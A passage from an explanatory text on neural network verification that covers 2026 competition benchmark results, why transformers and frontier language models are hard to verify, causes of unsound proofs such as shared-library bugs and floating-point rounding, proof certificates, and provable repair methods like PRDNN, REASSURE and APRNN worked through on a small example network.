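The 18 VGGNet16 problems all use the same photograph classifier, which has 138 million parameters, but their specifications range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 colour values. A single pixel affects only a few neurons in the first layer, because each of them takes input from only a small patch of the image. The other neurons in that layer have fixed values, so the verifier has far fewer unstable neurons to handle. Vibecheck proved the first 15 specifications in about 35 seconds each, took 18 minutes for the next and failed on the last two. α,β-CROWN needed about 18 minutes for each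 of the last three.

The two-level lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, but many of these are zero. The networks have only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the square of possible inputs into small pieces. PyRAT took at most 20 seconds on each problem.

The drone controller, by contrast, is small but hard to verify. Its network has only 275 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck were the only tools that proved any of the 68 specifications that hold. The benchmark concerns a Lyapunov function, a number that must keep falling as the drone moves so that the drone settles into a stable position. This property has to hold over large parts of the space of possible states, not just near one example.

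The permitted distance and the type of network also affect what can be verified. One benchmark contains traffic-sign classifiers with up to 1.8 million parameters, most of which can only be −1 or 1, to save memory and energy. The permitted distances range from 1 to 15, apparently measured in the brightness steps of an 8-bit image. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 specifications, and no tool proved any of the other nine. Training can help by making neurons stable, as described above, but it may reduce accuracy.

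Verifiers can also check properties other than whether the predicted class stays the same. A benchmark for object detection requires that, after any permitted change to the image, at least one predicted box still identifies the object. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases for a simplified version of the YOLO detector that takes 52 × 52 pixel images. In the extended track, it found a counterexample to each of 50 monotonicity specifications for ACAS Xu networks.

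### What makes transformers hard

Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, divide an image into patches or a text into tokens (words or parts of words). Their central operation, attention, lets each token draw on information from the others. For one token, with a list of numbers q computed from it and lists k_i and v_i computed from each token i, attention calculates

s_i = q·k_i
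w_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + …)
output = w_1·v_1 + w_2·v_2 + …

(Scaling factors are left out.) Both q and k_i depend on the input, as do w_i and v_i, so the network multiplies varying numbers by each other, whereas ReLU networks multiply them only by fixed weights.

The product t·(t − 1) shows the difficulty. Its true minimum for t between 0 and 1 is −0.25, but interval bounds treat the two factors as independent and give −1. Splitting the range of t in half improves the bound to −0.5, and splitting it into quarters gives −0.375. With further halving, the bound gets closer to −0.25 but never reaches it. Splitting a ReLU, by contrast, gives cases that are each exactly linear.

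α,β-CROWN extends branch and bound to such functions. Its developers contributed the vision transformer benchmark, which contains two small networks for CIFAR-10 with two and three layers. They replaced one of the usual operations, layer normalisation, with a simpler one. The networks classify only 60% and 62% of the test images correctly. The specifications allow every colour value to change by 1/255, and the time limit is 100 seconds. The designers excluded images for which an attack succeeded or a simple method could prove robustness, so the 123 proofs out of 200 are not a certified accuracy.

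Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems, taking about one second for each of those in the published list. The contest counted these answers as correct because no other tool found a counterexample, but no other tool came close to proving all 200. The 123 proofs by α,β-CROWN are therefore a more cautious estimate of how many of these problems tools can prove.

### How far language models have been reached

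The contest's safeNLP benchmark, which concerns chatbot safety, contains two small classifiers rather than language models. Each has 30 inputs, 128 ReLUs and two outputs. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. The other is for medical queries, where a chatbot might give harmful advice. A language model, Sentence-BERT, first converts each sentence into numbers for the classifier, and the proof does not cover this conversion.

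Each specification requires the network to answer correctly everywhere in the box around a sentence's rewordings. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to the other 662. These counterexamples may not correspond to real sentences. The proofs are also limited, because a new rewording may fall outside the box. A proof for "Are you a robot?" then does not cover that rewording, even if it means the same thing.

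Researchers have begun to work on verifying models that generate text. Ladner and colleagues list *ZonoGPT: Towards an Abstract Domain for Verifying Large GPT Models*, by Duong, Le and Nguyen, among the recent papers for NeuralSAT. An abstract domain is the type of set that a verifier calculates with, such as intervals or zonotopes. The 2026 contest had no benchmark for comparing tools on GPT-type models, so the vision transformers remain its clearest test of attention.

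*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies model checking to the generated text instead. PCTL is a logic for statements about probabilities, such as "with probability at least 0.99, none of the next 20 tokens is an insult". The number of texts to consider has to be limited. Even with only two possible tokens at each step, there would be about a million texts of 20 tokens, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴. Each check also covers only the continuations of one prompt, so a reworded prompt needs a new check.

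Some proofs about language models show only that the model was run correctly on a given input. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes zkGPT, which produces such a proof for GPT-2 in less than 25 seconds. This can protect a customer against a provider who secretly runs a cheaper model. But the proof doesn't show that the model's answer is right, or that a small change to the input wouldn't change it completely.

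### Will verification reach frontier models?

A common objection is that these methods will never apply to frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already had 175 billion parameters, over two million times as many as the larger vision transformer in the contest. Parameter count is an unreliable guide to how hard a network is to verify, but the other factors are unfavourable too. Language models use attention throughout, their inputs can be very long, and their designers do not usually train them to have stable neurons. Even a verifier that could handle any network would need a specification, and nobody has a formula for "gives no dangerous advice".

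The safeNLP paper suggests that small, verified classifiers could screen inputs before a larger system receives them. This is feasible with today's tools, but the guarantee covers only the classifier's decisions within the chosen boxes. It does not cover the larger model's answer to a harmful request that gets past the classifier.

A second option is to accept a statistical guarantee. NNV and n2v, two verifiers from Vanderbilt University, include a method based on conformal prediction that works for larger networks. In its simplest form, the method runs the network on 999 random inputs and records the lowest score for the correct answer. The probability that another input drawn the same way gives a lower score is at most 1 in 1,000. This calculation does not depend on the number of parameters. But the guarantee gives little protection against an attacker, who does not choose inputs at random.

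People can also check a model's output instead of the model itself, as with the plan validator described above. For example, a language model helped to write Vibecheck, but proving Vibecheck sound would require verifying the program, not the language model. Checking outputs works for plans, programs and mathematical proofs, because people can state precisely what makes them correct, but not for most advice or conversation.

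None of these replies amounts to a proof about a whole frontier model, and the objection seems right about such models for the foreseeable future. It is a much weaker argument against neural network verification in general, because many networks that control machines are small and have few inputs, like those of ACAS Xu.

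## Can a verifier's verdict be trusted?

A sound method never proves anything false, but users rely on a program that is supposed to implement the method. When such a program reports that a property holds, the verdict can mislead for four reasons:

- The verifier contains a bug.
- The verifier reasons about exact real numbers, while computers run networks with rounded ones.
- The program on the device differs from the model that the verifier checked.
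- The specification does not mean what its author intended.

False proofs are more dangerous than false counterexamples, because they can go unnoticed until the system fails.

### Wrong answers in the contest

In the regular track of the 2026 contest, eight of the 13 tools were penalized for wrong answers. Agate, an unfinished newcomer, received 955 penalties, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10 and SobolBox 2. CORA and α,β-CROWN received one each.

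Ladner and colleagues label these numbers "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. The numbers include false proofs, but a tool is also penalized if it correctly reports a violation without supplying a valid counterexample. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug in the code for processing counterexamples made them invalid, and Agate got credit for none.

NeuralSAT received 86 of its penalties on the benchmark about sentences. It proved 390 of the 418 specifications that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved there, so at most 28 of those penalties can concern specifications that hold. At least 58 concern specifications with a real counterexample, where NeuralSAT either reported a false proof or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The published totals don't separate these two errors.

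The contest can also miss false proofs, because it detects them only when another tool finds a counterexample. The designers of the vision transformer benchmark warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers, because few of its problems have counterexamples. In 2023, Marabou reported proofs for the whole benchmark, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. The contest would have had little chance of detecting a similar error in ACT's 200 proofs in 2026.

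### Planted counterexamples

To test verifiers without relying on other verifiers, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained networks with counterexamples that they had chosen themselves. They worked with 26 small networks of nine types, with 10 to 75 inputs each, and trained every network towards two goals:

1. At ten chosen points, the network should give the wrong class, but only by a small margin.
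2. Everywhere else near the training examples, it should resist attacks.

The goals conflict, so each training step used up to 300 recent attacks per example instead of only the latest. Zhou and colleagues then ran much stronger attacks, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every planted counterexample in a region where these attacks succeeded, which left 206. In the two networks they examined more closely, the counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 away from inputs the network classifies correctly. The benchmark also contains ordinary problems so that developers cannot assume every property fails.

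Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers. Their percentages imply that the 2023 version of Marabou wrongly reported 29 of the 206 properties as proved, and that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each did so for up to 10, depending on the settings. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no such errors, but neither supported the vision transformers, which account for 19 of the 2023 version's 29 errors.

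α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both used a library called auto_LiRPA to compute bounds, and it mishandled average pooling, an operation that slides a window over an image and averages the numbers inside. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width. In the test networks it moved by a different amount, and the library returned wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Since verifiers often share libraries and solvers, agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than it seems. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown.

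Kaulen and colleagues report that every problem in this benchmark had a counterexample in the 2025 contest. In the 2026 version, five tools proved 14 of the 60 properties. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on the 2026 version, and α,β-CROWN received its only penalty there.

Designers also know the right answers for networks built from logical formulas. They can ensure that a formula has a solution by choosing the solution first and adding only clauses that agree with it. They can ensure that a formula has no solution by starting from the contradiction "a" and "not a" and repeatedly replacing a clause c with the two clauses "c or b" and "c or not b", which together are equivalent to c. On the contest's benchmark of this kind, SuperSimple received 14 penalties and CORA one. These problems are sensitive to rounding because the output at a counterexample only just reaches the required value.

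### A rounding error that flips a decision

Most machine learning software uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. The computer rounds the result of each operation to the nearest such number.

Consider the small network at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.1250000149, the next 32-bit number after 0.125. With exact arithmetic, y = 2·x2 − 0.25 ≈ 0.00000003, so the network accepts. A computer that follows the network layer by layer gets a different result:

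1. x1 + x2 = 1.1250000149, which it rounds to 1.125.
2. x1 − x2 = 0.8749999851, which it rounds to 0.875.
3. y = 1.125 − 0.875 − 0.25 = 0, so the network rejects.

A verifier that uses exact arithmetic could prove that the network accepts this input, even though the running program would reject it. If the programmer instead uses the equivalent formula y = x2 + min(x1, x2) − 0.25, the same computer makes no rounding error on this input and accepts it, so two programs for the same mathematical function can give different results.

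The error is tiny here but grows with shorter number formats. BFloat16, a 16-bit format for specialised hardware, has only eight significant binary digits. If the computer rounds every step to this format, the network already rejects x2 = 0.1259765625, where the exact y is about 0.002. Errors also accumulate in larger networks. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) report in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that these errors are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs that neural network verifiers produce.

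One remedy is sound rounding, in which the verifier always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. For the input above, x1 + x2 then lies between 1.125 and 1.1250001192, and x1 − x2 between 0.8749999404 and 0.875. This places y between 0 and 0.00000018, an interval that contains both the exact result and the rounded one. The verifier therefore cannot prove acceptance and returns "unknown". PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only on ordinary processors, not on the graphics processors that make verification fast.

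Another remedy is to prove a margin larger than any possible rounding error. Within a distance of 0.37 from (1, 0.5), the small network's output is at least 0.01. With 32-bit numbers, rounding in its four additions and subtractions, two in the hidden layer and two in the output, can cause a total error of at most 0.0000004, so the program also accepts every input in that region. With BFloat16 the error bound is about 0.023, so a margin of 0.01 is too small for a proof.

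### When a counterexample counts

Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to judge. Before 2026, the contest accepted a counterexample if it violated the conditions of the specification by no more than a fixed tolerance. But a property can hold in the specified region and fail just outside it, so the contest could accept a counterexample to a property that holds.

Suppose the specification requires the small network to accept whenever x1 = 1 and x2 is at least 0.12501. The network satisfies this, since y is at least 0.00002 for all such inputs, and one tool could prove it. With a tolerance of 0.0001, another tool could submit x2 = 0.12495, where y = −0.0001, as a counterexample. The organisers would have counted both the proof and the counterexample as correct.

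Under the 2026 rule, the input must satisfy the specification exactly, so this counterexample fails. The organisers run the network on the submitted input with a fixed version of the software ONNX Runtime and ignore any output values that the tool reports. There are then three possible results:

- If the output also satisfies the conditions exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that claimed a proof receives a penalty.
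- If the output misses them by at most 0.0001, the tool gets full points, but the counterexample does not count against a proof by another tool.
- If it misses them by more, the answer is wrong.

In the example, a tool could still submit x2 = 0.12501, where y misses the required limit of 0 by 0.00002. Tools that contradict each other near a boundary can therefore both earn points, but such a counterexample no longer shows that a proof is wrong. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also rounds its numbers, so a borderline case might come out differently on another computer.

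### Verifying the code itself

ONNX model files don't specify every detail of the calculation, such as the order of operations. Programmers may compute a convolution with a faster algorithm that rounds differently, and the results of C's standard mathematical functions depend on the library. The obvious solution is to verify the program that will run.

Software verifiers can model 32-bit arithmetic exactly. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 small C programs, each with a property to check. The programs range from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The property holds in 450 programs and fails in 462. They knew the answers in advance from how they built the programs, from known counterexamples or, for simple functions, from trying every possible 32-bit input.

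Of 115 basic properties of mathematical and activation functions, 29 do not hold in 32-bit arithmetic. For instance, the SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), should never decrease as x increases, but its computed value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286.

On average, the software verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, an incorrect one on 3%, and none on the rest, so about one verdict in five was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer of a network at a time. Many also lacked full support for the standard mathematical functions, but supplying the code of these functions did not visibly improve the results.

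These tools cannot yet replace neural network verifiers, which handle far larger networks but mostly ignore the code. For now, it seems more practical to prove the property with a margin and to bound the program's rounding error separately. The program must still perform the operations that the error calculation assumes.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

A verifier's verdict can be correct but misleading if the query is wrong. Suppose a user wants to prove that the small network accepts every input with x2 between 0.15 and 0.85, but swaps the limits, so that the query requires x2 to be at least 0.85 and at most 0.15. No number meets both conditions, so the verifier correctly returns "unsatisfiable", which the user mistakes for a proof.

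To catch this mistake, the user can remove the condition on the output and rerun the query, which should then return an input. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), the paper that introduced NeuralSAT, suggests using unsat cores to understand why a property unexpectedly holds. An unsat core is a set of conditions from the query that contradict each other. If it contains only limits on the inputs, the input region is empty and the property would hold for any network.

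Changing a single symbol in a query can also change the result. The small network rejects the point (1, 0.125), where y = 0, and this point is exactly 0.375 from (1, 0.5). Within that distance, a query for y ≤ 0 finds the point, but a query for y < 0 is unsatisfiable. At the time of the contest, Agate's specification parser did not support strict inequalities such as "<". Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB comes with shared parsers, which reduce the risk that different tools interpret the same file differently, but they cannot detect a specification that differs from what the user meant.

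Researchers make such mistakes too. Manino and colleagues noticed a faulty component in the hardness proof by Katz and colleagues. A benchmark that used this component would have listed some false properties as true.

### Certificates for proofs

Verifiers are too complicated and too heavily optimised for anyone to prove them correct in practice, as Cordeiro and colleagues explain. Instead, a verifier can produce a certificate for each proof, which a much simpler program, the proof checker, can examine, so that only the checker has to be correct. Isac and others describe how to do this for neural networks in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), and the verifier Marabou can produce such certificates.

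A certificate consists mainly of a tree of cases and, for each final case, a list of multipliers that turn the constraints into a contradiction. It may also contain lemmas about the limits of individual neurons. For the claim that the small network never gives y ≤ 0 within 0.35 of (1, 0.5), it could look like this:

1. Lemma: adding x1 ≥ 0.65 and x2 ≥ 0.15 gives x1 + x2 ≥ 0.8, so the first ReLU is always active.
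2. Split: either x1 ≥ x2 or x1 ≤ x2.
3. If x1 ≥ x2, then y = 2·x2 − 0.25. Multiplying x2 ≥ 0.15 by 2 gives y ≥ 0.05, which contradicts y ≤ 0.
4. If x1 ≤ x2, then y = x1 + x2 − 0.25. Multiplying both limits from the lemma by 1 and adding them gives y ≥ 0.55, which is again a contradiction.

Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear constraints have no solution. Finding the cases and multipliers may take the verifier hours, but the checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility, then multiply and add. It needs no division, which makes its arithmetic more stable. If a rounding error led the verifier to a false conclusion, the check of that case fails and the user receives a warning.

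The checker can also have bugs. Marabou's original checker was written in C++, and its rounded arithmetic and code raised the same doubts as the verifier's. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a replacement in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. Its developers proved properties of the checker, including the mathematics behind the use of Farkas' lemma. This more reliable checking is slower, so an earlier version, described in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), lets users choose faster, unverified data structures or accept parts of a proof unchecked.

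Certificates protect against bugs in the verifier, but not against the other three problems. For example, any correct checker would accept a certificate showing that the small network accepts the input (1, 0.1250000149), although the 32-bit program rejects that input.

Certificates also take a lot of computing resources to produce and check. A counterexample is a single input, but a proof may need to cover a huge number of cases. If every true property had a reasonably short certificate, NP would equal coNP, which is a major open question in complexity theory. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that certificates use a lot of memory and that verifiers must switch off some optimisations to produce them. It proposes proving the property for a smaller, simplified network and linking this proof to the original network, but describes this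 as work in progress. The best algorithm in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reduced the size of proofs by 37% to 82% on average and the time to check them by 30% to 88%.

NeuralSAT's developers expected in 2023 that their tool could produce certificates with little extra work, because it already records why it rules out each case. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer have since published *Generating and checking DNN verification proofs*. The contest did not require certificates in 2026, but Ladner and colleagues name such a requirement as a longer-term goal. It would let the organisers check a proof even when no other tool can solve the problem.

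## How can a faulty network be repaired with a proof?

When a verifier finds a real counterexample, it has shown that the network violates its specification. Engineers usually continue training with the counterexample added to the data, often on a small set of new examples (fine-tuning). The new network may still violate the specification close to the counterexample, or even at it. Provable repair computes new weights, or extra parts for the network, so that the specification is guaranteed to hold.

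### What a repair has to achieve

Let θ be the list of all weights and biases, and f_θ the function that the network computes with them. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, call a network a repair if it satisfies the specification, and a minimal repair if it also changes the parameters as little as possible:

minimise ‖θ′ − θ‖ such that for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f_θ′(x))

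The user chooses how to measure the change, for example by the sum of all changes (L1) or the largest change (L∞). Many methods look for the smallest repair that changes only one layer.

In point repair, P is a finite list of inputs, such as 100 misclassified photographs, and the guarantee does not cover an input that differs from a listed one by even a single pixel. In region repair, P describes polytopes, which contain infinitely many inputs.

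A small change in the weights can alter many decisions that should have stayed the same. Drawdown is the resulting loss of previously correct behaviour. Researchers usually measure it on inputs unlike the repaired ones, as accuracy before the repair minus accuracy after it. They also measure generalisation, the gain in accuracy on inputs that resemble the repaired ones but were not part of the specification.

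Repair is harder than verification. A verifier checks whether any input violates the specification for one fixed set of weights, while a repair tool looks for a set of weights for which no input does. Checking one candidate set of weights is therefore a complete verification problem. In *Automated Repair of Neural Networks*, Cohen and Stricman (2022) place the general problem in a class believed to be harder than NP. They gave the whole problem to a general-purpose solver, which could handle networks with up to a few hundred parameters. Tools for larger networks have to either restrict what may change or add something to the network.

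### Repairing the small network

Suppose the small network must output at least 0.05 whenever x1 is within 0.4 of 1 and x2 is within 0.4 of 0.5. As with the smaller square above, the line x1 = x2 cuts this square into two linear regions. They are a pentagon and a triangle, which together have six distinct corners.

| Corner | h1 | h2 | y before repair | y after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.1) | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
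| (1.4, 0.1) | 1.5 | 1.3 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 1.2 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| (0.6, 0.9) | 1.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 1.8 | 0 | 1.55 | 1.65 |
| (1.4, 0.9) | 2.3 | 0.5 | 1.55 | 1.65 |

Two corners violate the requirement. Raising the output bias from −0.25 to −0.15 corrects both, which repairs the whole box. Every point of a polygon is a weighted average of its corners, and a linear function's value at that point is the same weighted average of its values at the corners, so it can't be lower than the lowest corner value. Six inequalities are therefore enough to enforce the requirement on infinitely many inputs.

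A program can find this repair by itself. Let a, b and c be the changes to the output layer's two weights and its bias. The two faulty corners require

−0.05 + 0.7·a + 0.5·b + c ≥ 0.05
−0.05 + 1.5·a + 1.3·b + c ≥ 0.05

and the other four corners give similar conditions. All of them are linear in a, b and c, so a linear programming solver finds the smallest solution quickly. If the sum of the changes counts, the best solution is c = 0.1 and nothing else, because c has the largest factor in the first condition. If only the largest change counts, the solver raises all three numbers by about 0.045.

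A point repair of (1, 0.1) alone would not have been enough. The smallest such repair raises the weight of h1 from 1 to 1.091, which brings y at that point to 0.05, but y is then only 0.014 at (0.6, 0.1).

The new bias also affects inputs outside the box. At (2, 0.1), the network used to reject with y = −0.05 and now accepts with y = 0.05. The specification requires a new decision for 1% of possible inputs, but the repair changes the decision for about 5%. If the old rejections outside the box were correct, the drawdown on evenly spread inputs is about 4 percentage points.

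A minimal repair usually leaves the worst inputs exactly at the limit, so requiring at least 0.05 instead of anything above 0 allows for rounding errors.

### Why earlier layers are harder to change

The corners in the table stayed where they were because only the output layer changed. Suppose instead that the repair may change only the weight of x2 in the second hidden neuron, so that

h2 = ReLU(x1 − w·x2)

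with w = 1 in the original network. Setting w to 2 also repairs the box. But it moves the boundary between the linear regions from x1 = x2 to x1 = 2·x2, and two of the six corners move with it, to (0.6, 0.3) and (1.4, 0.7). In general, a program that checked only the old corners could miss a violation at a new one.

The output at a fixed input is no longer linear in the new weight either. At (1, 0.8), y rises with w until w reaches 1.25, after which the ReLU is inactive and y stays the same. Linear programming cannot handle such bends, and Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that repairing even a single layer is NP-hard in general. They mention an earlier verifier-based method that repaired only three points of a collision-avoidance network in a few days.

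### Separating the switches from the values

Sotoudeh and Thakur remove the bends with a tool called PRDNN, which gives the network two copies of its weights. The activation copy only determines which ReLUs are active. The value copy computes the output, but each of its ReLUs is active exactly when its counterpart in the activation copy is, whatever its own input. Both copies start with the same weights, so the doubled network initially computes the same function as the original. The repair then changes one layer of the value copy. The linear regions stay fixed, and the output at every input depends linearly on the changes, so the method with corners works for any layer.

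With w = 2 in the value copy of the small network, h2 is x1 − 2·x2 wherever x1 exceeds x2, even if this is negative, and 0 elsewhere. The output is then 3·x2 − 0.25 on one side of the line x1 = x2 and x1 + x2 − 0.25 on the other. At (0.6, 0.6) these formulas give 1.55 and 0.95, so the output jumps at the line. The program therefore has to check each corner on the line once for each region, which makes eight checks instead of six. Fu and Li (2021) criticise this discontinuity in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*. It is a problem for robustness because a tiny change in the input can now cause a large change in the output.

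If the solver finds a solution, the repaired network provably satisfies the specification, and no smaller change to that layer of the value copy would satisfy it. If the solver finds none, no change to that layer can satisfy the specification. Point repair works with almost any activation function, because the value copy can replace a curved function with its tangent at the point the activation copy has reached. Region repair requires a network made of linear pieces and a list of all linear regions in the polytope, which Sotoudeh and Thakur could compute only for lines and two-dimensional planes.

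Sotoudeh and Thakur tested point repair on SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters, which they reduced to nine classes. It was 93.6% accurate on ordinary photographs but only 18.6% accurate on 752 photographs of a type that classifiers often get wrong. PRDNN could correct all 752 by changing any one of seven layers. It proved that no repair existed in two other layers, and it ran out of time on one more. The best repair took eight and a half minutes and had a drawdown of 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning that also corrected every photograph had a drawdown of at least 13.4 points. The comparison slightly favours PRDNN, because Sotoudeh and Thakur chose the layer with the lowest drawdown using the same photographs on which they reported it.

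They tested region repair on handwritten digits in fog. Each region was a line of images from a clear digit to its foggy version, and the network had to give the same answer at every density of fog. One hundred lines produced 16,024 corners. Repairing the last layer took 18 seconds and raised the accuracy on 10,000 other foggy images from 19.5% to 65.5%, with a drawdown of 5.9 points. Fine-tuning on sampled images did better with well-chosen settings, reaching 79.5% with a drawdown of 3.2 points, but much worse with others. It also gives no guarantee for fog densities between the samples.

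The third experiment used the ACAS Xu network that Katz and colleagues had found to violate a rule about large vertical separation. The rule covers a five-dimensional region, so Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired ten two-dimensional slices of it, with more than 150,000 corners. The rule also allows either of two advisories, but linear programming cannot express "or", so at each corner they required whichever of the two the network already ranked higher.

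The repair took 21 seconds, and the network still decided correctly on all 5,466 sampled points where it had been correct before. The repair also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 counterexamples outside the slices, but the network still violates the rule on the other 290. A repair existed only for the last layer. Since no ReLU follows that layer, the repaired network is equivalent to an ordinary network without a second copy.

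### A patch for one region

Any change to the original weights can affect inputs far from the fault. Fu and Li therefore leave the weights alone. Their tool, REASSURE, adds a patch, a small ReLU network whose output is zero except in the faulty linear region and a narrow strip around it. For the five-sided part of the box, which contains both faulty corners, it works as follows:

1. Find a linear function p that lifts y to at least 0.05 throughout the region and whose largest value there is as small as possible. Here p is simply the constant 0.1.
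2. For each side of the region, build a function that is 1 where the input is on the correct side and falls to 0 within a short distance beyond it. For the side x1 ≤ 1.4, let z = 1.4 − x1 and use ReLU(γ·z + 1) − ReLU(γ·z), which reaches 0 once x1 exceeds 1.4 by 1/γ.
3. Add up these functions for all five sides, subtract 4 and apply another ReLU. The result, g, is 1 in the region and 0 a little way outside it.
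4. Use g to switch p on and off. The repaired output is y + 0.1·g.

With γ = 10, the patch has no effect at points more than 0.1 beyond any side of the box, so the network still rejects (2, 0.1). But at (1.42, 0.1), just outside the box, g is 0.8 and y rises from −0.05 to 0.03, which changes the decision. A larger γ narrows the strip around the box where the patch still has an effect, but makes the slope there steeper. With γ = 100, the output changes by 10 per unit of x1 in the strip, where the original network did not depend on x1. The output remains continuous, but a more local patch can make the network less robust at the patch's edge.

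If two faulty regions share a border, adding both patches would correct the output twice on that border. REASSURE therefore applies the first patch to both regions and then adds the difference between the two patches in the second region.

Fu and Li prove that the method finds a patch for every faulty linear region. If γ is large enough, regions that do not touch the repaired one keep exactly the same outputs, and neighbouring regions that satisfied the specification still satisfy it. They also prove that no other repair that is linear on the faulty region has a smaller maximum effect on the output. These guarantees cover only inputs that are in the specification or far enough from the patch. In the example, the specification doesn't cover (1.42, 0.1), so the changed decision there doesn't contradict the theorems.

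A region with hundreds of dimensions can have far too many corners to list. REASSURE can avoid listing them by using multipliers like those in the proof certificates described above. Solving for the patch and the multipliers at the same time is still a linear programming problem.

One experiment used HCAS, a simplified collision-avoidance network with three inputs and about 3,000 parameters. The network must advise "strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, but it violated this rule in 87 linear regions. REASSURE repaired them all in 2.5 seconds, and accuracy fell from 97.9% to 97.8%, compared with 85.6% after repair with PRDNN. Each REASSURE patch adds 66 parameters on average, so 87 patches add about 5,700, nearly twice as many as the original network has. PRDNN adds 3,000 regardless of how many regions it repairs.

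Fu and Li report that repairing a network on 100 misclassified images of handwritten digits raised its test accuracy from 98.0% to 99.0%. But those images came from the test set, and if it was the usual set of 10,000 images, correcting them accounts for the entire gain. The results for 10, 20 and 50 images follow the same pattern. The patches did no measurable harm, but they corrected almost no other images.

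For large image networks, the patch can start at a late hidden layer instead of the input. The patch then affects only a small region of that layer's values, but this doesn't guarantee that it affects only nearby images. Fu and Li tried this on a version of AlexNet with about 60 million parameters. Correcting the network's errors on 50 photographs lowered its accuracy on other photographs from 83.1% to 81.3%, compared with 68.9% after repair with PRDNN.

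### Keeping the architecture

PRDNN and REASSURE change the structure of the network, so a company may have to adapt the software or chip that runs it. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) presents APRNN, which changes only the weights and biases. APRNN describes each region by listing its corners.

These corners are enough if the repaired network is linear on the whole region, which a repair can ensure. In the small network, x1 − x2 never falls below −0.3 in the box, so adding 0.3 to the second neuron's sum makes that neuron active throughout. Raising the output bias to 0.15 as well makes the output 2·x2 − 0.15 everywhere in the box, and checking the box's four corners proves that it is at least 0.05. The boundary between the linear regions has moved out of the box, so the program needn't search for it. However, the network loses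 its bend there, and outputs in the former triangle change although they were never faulty.

APRNN supports convolutional, pooling and residual layers, and requires only that activation functions have some linear pieces. Tao and colleagues report that it is more efficient, scales better and generalises better than PRDNN and REASSURE on networks for handwritten digits, ImageNet and ACAS Xu. But listing a region's corners is practical only when there are few of them. A box around the five inputs of ACAS Xu has 32 corners, whereas a box around a digit image with 784 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴.

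### Bounds that contain the new weights

Verifiers compute bounds on the output over such boxes instead of listing their corners, and a repair tool can do the same if it treats the weights as unknowns. The interval bound 0.55 − 1.2·w in the certified training example was already of this kind, since it showed which values of w make it positive. *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) describes PREPARED, a tool that does this with linear relaxation. The tool expresses the output bounds in terms of the new parameters and then looks for parameters for which these bounds prove the specification.

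Suppose that only the output bias c of the small network may change. In the box, x1 − x2 lies between −0.3 and 1.3, so the upper line for the second ReLU gives

y ≥ (x1 + x2) − 0.8125·(x1 − x2 + 0.3) + c

The right-hand side is smallest at (0.6, 0.1), where it equals 0.05 + c, so the requirement is certain to hold if c is at least 0. The proof is valid, but the repair raises the bias by 0.25 when 0.1 would have been enough. The repaired network accepts every input except those with x2 = 0. Because a loose bound can make the repaired network worse, tight bounds matter even more in repair than in verification, where a loose bound takes extra time or leads to the answer "unknown".

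Tao and Thakur tested PREPARED on networks from the verification contest that violated required properties. They also used it to make image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet locally robust, along with a version of the language model BERT that judges whether a text is positive or negative. In another experiment, they trained a network to model a geological process while obeying physical constraints. They report that PREPARED was more efficient and effective than earlier methods.

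The table compares the example repairs of the small network. The second column covers all possible inputs, and only 1% need a new decision.

| Repair | Inputs whose decision changes | Lowest y in the box |
|---|---|---|
| Output bias, exact corners | 5.3% | 0.05 |
| All three output parameters by the same amount | 7.0% | 0.05 |
| Hidden weight in a separate value copy (as in PRDNN) | 3.9% | 0.05 |
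| Local patch with γ = 10 (as in REASSURE) | 1.9% | 0.05 |
| Whole box made linear | 5.4% | 0.05 |
| Output bias, bound from linear relaxation | 12.9% | 0.20 |

This example shows that "smallest change" is ambiguous. Of the first two repairs, one minimizes the sum of the changes and the other minimizes the largest change, and they affect different numbers of inputs. The example is too small to rank the tools, which may change many more parameters at once.

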